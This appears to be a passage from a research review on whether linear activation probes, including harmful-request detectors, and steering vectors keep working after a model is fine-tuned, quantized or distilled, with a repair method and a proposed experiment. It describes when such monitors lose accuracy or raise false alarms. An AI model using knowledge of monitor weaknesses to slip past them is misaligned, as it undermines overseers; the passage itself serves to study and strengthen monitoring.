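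Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found large geometric changes between models that had little effect on probes. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and the other trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Each successor received the same tokens as its base model. The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the change was −0.015 to +0.053.

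For two round Gaussian classes, a probe's separation scales with the cosine of the rotation angle. A rotation of 30° therefore leaves 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

The AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, however, and the threshold transferred less well. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms 29 to 42% of the time in the base models and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models. A probe may therefore need a new threshold even if its direction still works.

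*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found many more failures. It tested probes for four properties in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%.

The two studies agree better than these figures suggest. Duan's probe for whether a model should refuse a request used XSTest, the same prompts on which Tsatsos trained his probes. Duan's probe lost at least 0.05 in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe that detects personal information. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on what the probe detects, which a single drift score for the whole model doesn't capture.

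Geometry measured before the update also adds little to predictions of a probe's loss. Duan predicted each probe's loss from the model, property, layer and kind of update, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the actual losses. Adding the probe's original performance and related measures raised this to 0.681. Adding geometric measures, including the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, raised it to 0.703.

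When an old probe fails, the information is usually still there. New probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the cases tested. Duan also repaired probes without new labels. He ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped activation:

score = w·(A h_new) + b

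The repair restored the AUROC of the probes for personal information to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The probes for harmful requests reached 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the models.

Steering vectors may transfer less well, though there is less evidence on them. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and exchanged them between related models. In base models, vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematical versions gave 28 to 74% of the improvement that the base model's own vectors gave. Reusing vectors after an update means transferring them in the other direction, from the old model to the new one, so the losses may differ.

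After fine-tuning, it is sensible to retest the old probe or vector on labelled examples, even if drift is low. If a probe's AUROC has not fallen, only its threshold needs checking. If it has, the probe can be realigned or refitted. Drift is easy to measure, so it could still be used to flag possible problems between tests.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

To show that geometry helps to choose a model, researchers would have to predict how well steering changes generated text in models they haven't yet steered. A suitable experiment would have these steps:

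1. Choose at least 30 language models from as many separate families as possible, and about 20 behaviours, including some that the models resist.
2. For each model and behaviour, compute label alignment, SNR, directional agreement, probe accuracy and feature-split stability on one set of examples. Fix the rule for choosing the layer in advance.
3. Compute a difference of means from the same examples. Scale it to a fixed fraction of the typical distance between natural activations at that layer, so that models with longer activations don't seem harder to steer.
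4. Choose the strength on validation prompts, then steer on new ones. Measure the change in behaviour, the share of anti-steerable inputs, and the loss of relevance and fluency. Subtract the effect of vectors from unrelated contrast pairs.
5. For each behaviour separately, correlate every score with steerability across models. Then predict the results for families left out of the analysis.

Comparing models within each behaviour matters because a correlation over all the data could arise entirely from differences in difficulty between behaviours. Such a correlation would not help in choosing a model.

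The number of model families also matters, because models from the same family don't provide independent evidence. With 14 independent families, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.81.

Label alignment should be compared with two simple alternatives, probe accuracy and the model's average steerability on the other behaviours. The most practical measure is how much steerability is lost by choosing the highest-scoring model instead of the most steerable one. If choosing by label alignment loses clearly less than choosing by either alternative, Raju's claim holds for language models. If it does no better than choosing by probe accuracy, the original result was probably about classification. If it does no better than choosing at random, label alignment is no use for choosing a model, even if it predicts which behaviours are easy to steer.

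Until someone runs this experiment, anyone choosing among a few models can steer each one and compare the results. Measuring label alignment already requires labelled examples, which are enough to compute a steering vector and try it on a hundred prompts.
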